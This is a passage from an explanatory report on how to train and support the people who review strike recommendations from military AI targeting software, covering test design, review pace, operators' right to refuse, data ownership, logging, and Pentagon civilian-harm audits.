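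Even a perfect score is weaker evidence about real errors than the arithmetic suggests, because the calculation treats each planted error as an independent sample of the errors the reviewer will meet. Twenty-nine tankers photographed in the same town on the same morning are closer to one test repeated 29 times. Instructors can also plant only the errors they have thought of, while an enemy tries to create others. Nor can a test catch a mistake in its own answer key. If an instructor had used the Minab site as an example of a correct target, the reviewer would have been marked right for accepting the software's identification of the school as a naval facility.

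A pass is therefore best treated as a minimum. An operator who misses errors that her instructors planted is unlikely to catch errors that nobody expected, but one who catches the planted errors may still miss unexpected ones. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a rocket carrier or a group of children that the software has not marked, because the Berlin students who learned to catch one kind of failure remained vulnerable to the other.

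### Training the commander

The commander in the tanker case needed training at least as much as the operator did, because he set the 60-second limit. He should be able to work out why most trucks on a list can be harmless despite a score of 92%, and know how his operators perform at different speeds.

An exercise can make the choice between faster and slower review concrete. Suppose a hypothetical unit's tests show that its operators catch 30% of errors in one minute and 80% in five. A real unit could measure its own rates. On 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, the slower review takes about 67 more hours of work and stops 25 more errors, or about two hours and 40 minutes of extra work for each mistaken strike it prevents. A commander who has seen such figures may still choose the faster review when rockets are about to land on a city, but he can no longer claim he didn't know that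 it would miss more errors.

Commanders also need to know how their orders interact with the machine. In an exercise with his own Patriot batteries, the tactical director in the F/A-18 case could have learned that an order to get ready might make them fire. A lecture on automation might not have covered that combination of settings. Automation bias also affects teams, so a commander who reviews an operator's approvals should practise on cases in which both the operator and the software are wrong.

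### What armed forces teach now

In the best-documented change to military training, the US Army now teaches Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks this is not enough, and the spacecraft experiments support his view, since students who had only been told to be careful did badly when the failure occurred.

Much less is public about training for targeting software. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires training but does not set the share of errors an operator must catch. Published accounts of Maven describe how many targets it can process, but not how many hours its users train, which of its failures they see, or whether they must pass a test again after an update.

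The last question has already come up, because Palantir reportedly added the new warning function to Maven after the strike on Minab. It is not publicly known whether Central Command then retrained Maven's users.

Armies have a good reason to keep secret which vehicles the software confuses, because an enemy that knew could disguise its rocket carriers as those vehicles. That reason does not apply to how often operators take a test, what mark they need or how many fail.

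## What the institution around the operator must provide

An operator who catches every planted error in training still cannot tell that a database entry is ten years old or give herself more than 60 seconds to decide. Other people control the data and the time limit, and the evidence on what they should do comes mainly from practitioners' advice and official audits.

### Advice from 49 specialists

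The AutoPractices Project recommends 54 practices, which cover a military AI system from the first decision about its purpose to its retirement. The researchers recruited 49 political, technical, legal, military and civil-society experts. Between October 2024 and March 2025 they circulated an open-ended survey. They also interviewed participants and held two workshops, one online and one in Denmark, where people discussed a fictional scenario about difficult trade-offs. They then sent a draft to the 21 workshop participants and revised it after receiving their comments.

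This method is of little use for deciding which practices matter most, because the toolkit does not show how many participants supported each one. Nobody tested whether armies that follow the advice make fewer mistaken attacks. The project also started from the assumption that human agency should be strengthened, so it was poorly suited to finding out when more human involvement does harm.

### A pace that staff can sustain

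Operators who face more recommendations than they can examine will approve some of them without real judgement. The AutoPractices Project recommends limits on the overall speed of decisions and warns about fatigue, especially among people who work with several systems at once. It does not say how many approvals a person can handle in an hour, so an army would have to find out by testing its own operators.

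The commander then has to match the workload to the staff. Suppose the software proposes 60 targets an hour and operators need five minutes to review each one. That is 300 minutes of work every hour, which takes six operators if each rests for ten minutes of each hour. If only three are on shift, they can review 30 targets, and the other 30 have to wait or be dropped. The commander should decide in advance which targets those are. Otherwise the three operators will probably keep up by spending only two and a half minutes on each target.

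The toolkit also suggests that several operators review a decision. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they would miss 2 errors out of 50, while one reviewer alone would miss 10. But if six of the ten errors each reviewer misses come from an outdated database they both consulted, a little over six would still get through. Requiring both to approve would also raise the share of correct recommendations they reject, from 10% to 19% if each rejects 10% independently. A second reviewer is most useful if she uses a different source of information and does not know what the first one decided.

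### The right to refuse

In 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Military Times reported that the congressional hearing of September 2026 opened with this story.

Ellison had the authority to wait, but an operator whose superior wants the list finished may not dare to press the "refuse" button. The AutoPractices Project recommends ways to slow down, override or switch off a system, and a culture in which people give honest feedback. It offers little guidance on protecting an operator from a superior who resents the delay.

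An army's orders could protect an operator who refuses a strike. She would give a one-sentence reason for refusing, and the strike would stay on hold until someone supplied new information. A superior could overrule her, but only under his own name and with a written reason. Her performance review would leave out the number of targets she refused, since tests with planted errors are a better way to find out whether she refuses too many. If the time for review ran out before she responded, the system would treat her silence as a refusal.

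The requirement for new information prevents superiors from taking a refused target to other operators until one approves it. If each operator catches 80% of errors, a wrong target has a 20% chance of getting past one operator. If a superior can try up to three operators, the chance rises to 49%.

These rules would not suit every weapon. The ship's gun cannot treat an officer's silence as refusal, because a missile may arrive before the officer has finished thinking. The captain has to decide when to accept the risk of letting the gun fire without the officer's approval, and allow it only against incoming missiles over clear sea.

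### Target data with an owner

Nobody had corrected the database entry for the school in Minab, even though an analyst had noted changes at the site in a separate system. This can happen when many people can read an entry but none of them is responsible for keeping it accurate.

The intelligence organisation that maintains the database should therefore make a particular post responsible for each entry, so that the responsibility remains when the person in that post leaves. Each entry should show its sources, the date it was last checked and an expiry date, after which software can no longer recommend the site as a target. If an analyst records a doubt about an entry in one database, every linked database should suspend the entry until whoever holds that post resolves the doubt. The AutoPractices Project likewise recommends tracing where data came from and what happened to it later.

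This would take few staff. Checking a hypothetical database of 10,000 sites once a year, at 20 minutes per site, would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time analysts. The main danger is that owners will renew entries without checking them. Requiring a recent image with every renewal would make that harder.

### What the operator sees

Developers can make a wrong recommendation easier to catch by showing what it is based on. The AutoPractices Project calls for screens that display the data points that led the software to pick a target and make clear when the software is not working as expected. It prefers interfaces that offer several options to ones that nudge the user towards a single answer. But it warns that too much information overloads people, and recommends involving users in the design.

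The tanker operator's screen could have replaced "92%" with three statements: "In tests on local trucks, about one flagged vehicle in ten was a rocket carrier," "The image is 40 minutes old," and "Nobody has checked for people nearby." The developer would have to build this display, but the tester would have to supply the error rate.

Operators also need to know how certain they must be before they approve. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the US Joint Staff had standardised the terms for levels of confidence across its doctrine, but not the level an officer needs before treating a target as positively identified. Doctrine is also official advice, which commands need not follow as they would an order. The Joint Staff replied that its task was only to standardise the terminology. Even if that is correct, two commands could use "positive identification" for very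 different levels of certainty.

### Testing people and software together

The safety of the people beside the tanker depended on how often the software mistook harmless trucks for rocket carriers and on how many of those mistakes operators approve when they have 60 seconds to review each one. A test of the software alone could have measured only the first.

The AutoPractices Project recommends that independent experts test systems with their intended users, and that governments not rely solely on suppliers' claims or allies' results. Testers must be free to conclude that the army should not use the system at all. The project's toolkit also warns that staff can end up merely working through a checklist to get a product delivered. To reduce that risk, testers should report to someone other than the developer or the commander waiting for the software.

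At the September hearing, Mysyshyn said tests should include realistic time pressure and establish whether operators can interrupt a system, Military Times reported. Chapa, another witness, pointed out that small changes to a statistical system's input can change its output substantially. A tester could therefore photograph the same tanker from several angles, in clean and dusty conditions, and compare the scores.

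Testing has to continue after updates, including those the supplier did not make. According to the AutoPractices Project, some systems will change during operations as units collect new data and retrain the models on it. If units do not report these changes, the tester's results may no longer apply to the software in use.

### Logs and feedback

Investigators need to see what the operator saw, because she may misremember it and the software may have changed since. The AutoPractices Project proposes an equivalent of an aircraft's "black box", which could simply send data to remote storage. For the tanker strike, it would have to preserve the image and score on the screen, the sources the operator opened and for how long, her decision, her reason, and the order that set the time limit. The army would also have to keep the exact version of the software she used, so that investigators could run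 the image through it again.

The amount of data is manageable. At ten megabytes per decision, 1,000 decisions a day would add ten gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Secrecy is a more serious problem, because an enemy could learn a lot from captured logs. Encryption and strict access rules can reduce that risk. A copy of the logs should also go to an office outside the command that carried out the strike, so that the people under investigation cannot withhold or alter the only record.

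A log may still not explain why an opaque model produced its score, as Chapa warned, and it protects no one if nobody reads it. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, according to Military Times. A yes or no would soon mean little if Maven handles almost every target, so it would be more useful to describe what the software recommended and what the reviewer could check. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, wanted the Pentagon to review whether AI-assisted systems had correctly identified their targets. Such reviews should include strikes that prompted no complaint, because otherwise the military will learn only from its most visible mistakes.

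The channels that Bode recommends for operators to report problems to developers are of little use if the reports go unanswered. The contract should require the supplier to answer within a set time, and the tester should be able to suspend the software until it does.

If developers treat every approval in this feedback as proof that the software was right, they will use the operator's mistake to train the next version to identify water tankers as rocket carriers. The AutoPractices Project therefore wants people to review feedback before developers use it in an update.

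### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

A lawyer can tell a commander whether a planned strike would be lawful, and a civilian-harm specialist can find out who lives or works near the target. The Pentagon began expanding its civilian-harm staff in 2022 but later let much of the programme lapse, as the Department of Defense Inspector General documented in May 2026.

The programme's action plan of August 2022 had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. By February 2025 the Pentagon had a steering committee of senior officials, a department-wide policy, dedicated staff and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to provide expertise and training. The Army had also revived a school for "red teams", groups that challenge the assumptions behind a plan, partly to prevent misidentification of targets. The inspector general rated most of the objectives as mostly complete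 at that point, seven according to the report's main text and six according to its appendix.

That month, the acting head of policy and the Army secretary each proposed abolishing the center or cutting it back sharply. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the commands made cuts without one. An official at one command said it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. The center lost leaders and many employees. The Army stopped paying for the red-team instructors and for a data platform that would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard format. As of September 2025, the steering committee had not met since December 2024, and the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all 11 objectives.

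The cuts do not explain all of this. The committee took until December 2024 to name the offices responsible for each action, and an official admitted that the data in its tracking tool was incomplete and inaccurate. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring and training people. Users tested the data platform before the Army suspended the work and found it still unusable.

Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a civilian-casualty policy and to operate the center. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, and recommended a plan specifying the staff and tools the department needs and the risks it is accepting. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied in December 2025 that the department already complied with the law because it had appointed the required senior official and the center still had full-time staff. He said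 the plan was unnecessary, but that a review of the policy would finish by the end of 2026. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the official to develop the policy and oversee compliance with it. Colby's reply does not establish whether the official and the center can do their work.

The other recommendation was that the Joint Staff give commands sample guidance and training materials, including on cognitive bias. The Joint Staff replied that it already shared such material and could not speed up its process without risking quality. The inspector general listed both recommendations as unresolved.

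Critics considered the report too mild. A former chief of harm assessments at the center called it a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). An article in Just Security reports concerns that the office may not be politically independent, because of the new inspector general's actions and previous affiliation with the Trump administration. It also argues that the findings show the Pentagon is violating federal law, a stronger claim than the inspector general made. In July, ten Democratic lawmakers told Hegseth that his cuts had left the department unable to comply. Legal advice has also suffered because Hegseth's Pentagon fired the military's top lawyers, as The Intercept reported in August.

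The inspector general's report is strong evidence about staff, meetings and money, even though officials refused to let the evaluators observe a committee meeting or use the tracking tool. It does not cover AI or measure whether the cuts led to more civilian deaths, as Joint Staff and command officials predicted they would. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the plan's effects. The Pentagon disagreed, so it never had an agreed way to show whether the programme was working.

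### After a mistaken strike

The inspector general found that most American commands had set up cells to assess reports of civilian harm, but only a few had practised using them. The Joint Staff had not set minimum standards, such as a list of questions that every assessment must cover. The Intercept reported that, on the day the inspector general's report came out, the top US commander of the war in Iran said the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned data platform might have helped collect and compare such reports, but someone would still have had to examine images and speak to witnesses.

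The state should assign the investigation of a strike to people outside the command that carried it out and give them direct access to the logs. Discipline should depend on what each person had a duty to do and whether they had the means to do it. Someone who promptly reports an honest mistake should be safe from punishment, or operators will stop reporting. That protection should not cover recklessness or attempts to hide evidence.

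Compensation needs its own procedure, because a family that has lost its home cannot wait years for the army to decide who was at fault. The inspector general found that some of the Pentagon's rules on responding to civilian harm still needed updating.

### Who does what in the tanker case

All six people in the tanker case could have assumed that someone else was checking the software. The AutoPractices Project recommends a guide to everyone's role before development begins. For the tanker software, it could look like this, with advisers and an investigator added:

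| Role | Duty | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement official | Specify the targets and region, and buy only with rights to test the software and keep logs | Contract and statement of intended use |
| Developer | Document which trucks the training data contains, show sources on the screen, and answer error reports | Data description, version history and replies |
| Tester | Test on local trucks with real operators at the planned pace, repeat after updates, and block unsafe use | Signed report with error rates and limits |
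| Analyst | Date and source each item of intelligence, and pass on doubts | Database entry with its owner and last check |
| Legal and civilian-harm advisers | Advise on the law and on civilians near likely targets | Written advice and the commander's response |
| Commander | Read the test report, set the review time, and provide enough staff | Signed order with reasons for the pace |
| Operator | Compare a second source, then approve, refuse or ask for time | Log of the screen, the decision and the reason |
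| Investigator | Examine every role after a suspected mistake | Findings for the state and the families |

The records are most useful if each one must exist before the next person can act. Under that rule, the commander would have needed a test report before using the software, and he would have learned from it that about nine in ten flagged trucks were harmless. He would then have had to sign an order explaining why 60 seconds was enough. If he had signed it anyway, an investigator would have had good reason to start with him instead of the operator.

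A table like this can also do harm if people sign their part without doing the work, or if an army gives the operator a duty to compare sources but provides only one. Nobody should have to accept a duty without the time, information and authority to carry it out. The commander may need to skip a step in an emergency, but the exception should expire quickly and his superior should review it.

### Whether the checks cost lives

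One objection to requiring review is that a rocket crew can fire and drive away while an operator looks for a second image. An army whose reviews are always slower than the enemy's attacks will lose its own soldiers and civilians. Speed is also an official aim of the Pentagon. Its 2023 AI strategy called for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", Military Times reported. Its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force.

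Whether a slower review saves lives depends on how accurate the target list is and how much harm the real targets do during the delay. Suppose the software flags 100 vehicles, of which 90 are rocket carriers and 10 are mistakes, and with four extra minutes of review, operators catch 80% of the mistakes instead of 30%. The delay would prevent five more mistaken strikes. If each would have killed three civilians, that saves 15 lives. If 5% of the rocket carriers fire during those four minutes and each kills two people, nine people die. If 10% fire, 18 people die, and the faster review is better.

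The result is different for the tanker software, which flags nine rocket carriers and 79 harmless trucks. The same extra time would prevent about 40 mistaken strikes and save about 120 people. Even if all nine rocket carriers fired and each killed ten people, the delay would lead to 90 deaths. These casualty figures are invented, and they leave out correct targets that slower reviewers might reject. But they show why a commander needs to know the error rate before claiming that speed saves lives.

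Many of the supports do not slow the strike, because testers, database owners and most advisers do their work beforehand and a log runs in the background. Mistakes also take up the army's time. Joint Staff and command officials told the inspector general that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and takes staff away from their usual duties.

Software can also do some of the checking. Feldstein told the hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Suppose ten of 1,000 sites have changed since their last check, and a program finds nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the unchanged sites. Analysts would look at about 59 sites, which at 20 minutes each would take about 20 hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole list.

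The program would still miss one changed site, and a random check of 50 unflagged sites would have only about a 5% chance of finding it. The program should at least use different data than the software that proposed the targets, and preferably come from a different supplier, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Automated checks can compare a target with recent images or with the rules, but they cannot test whether the rules are right. Mysyshyn warned that AI would not correct a system built on the idea that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target. Feldstein made a similar point about the civilian harm that commanders accept. If they allow up to 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter, software that checks each strike against that limit will approve one expected to kill 19 civilians.
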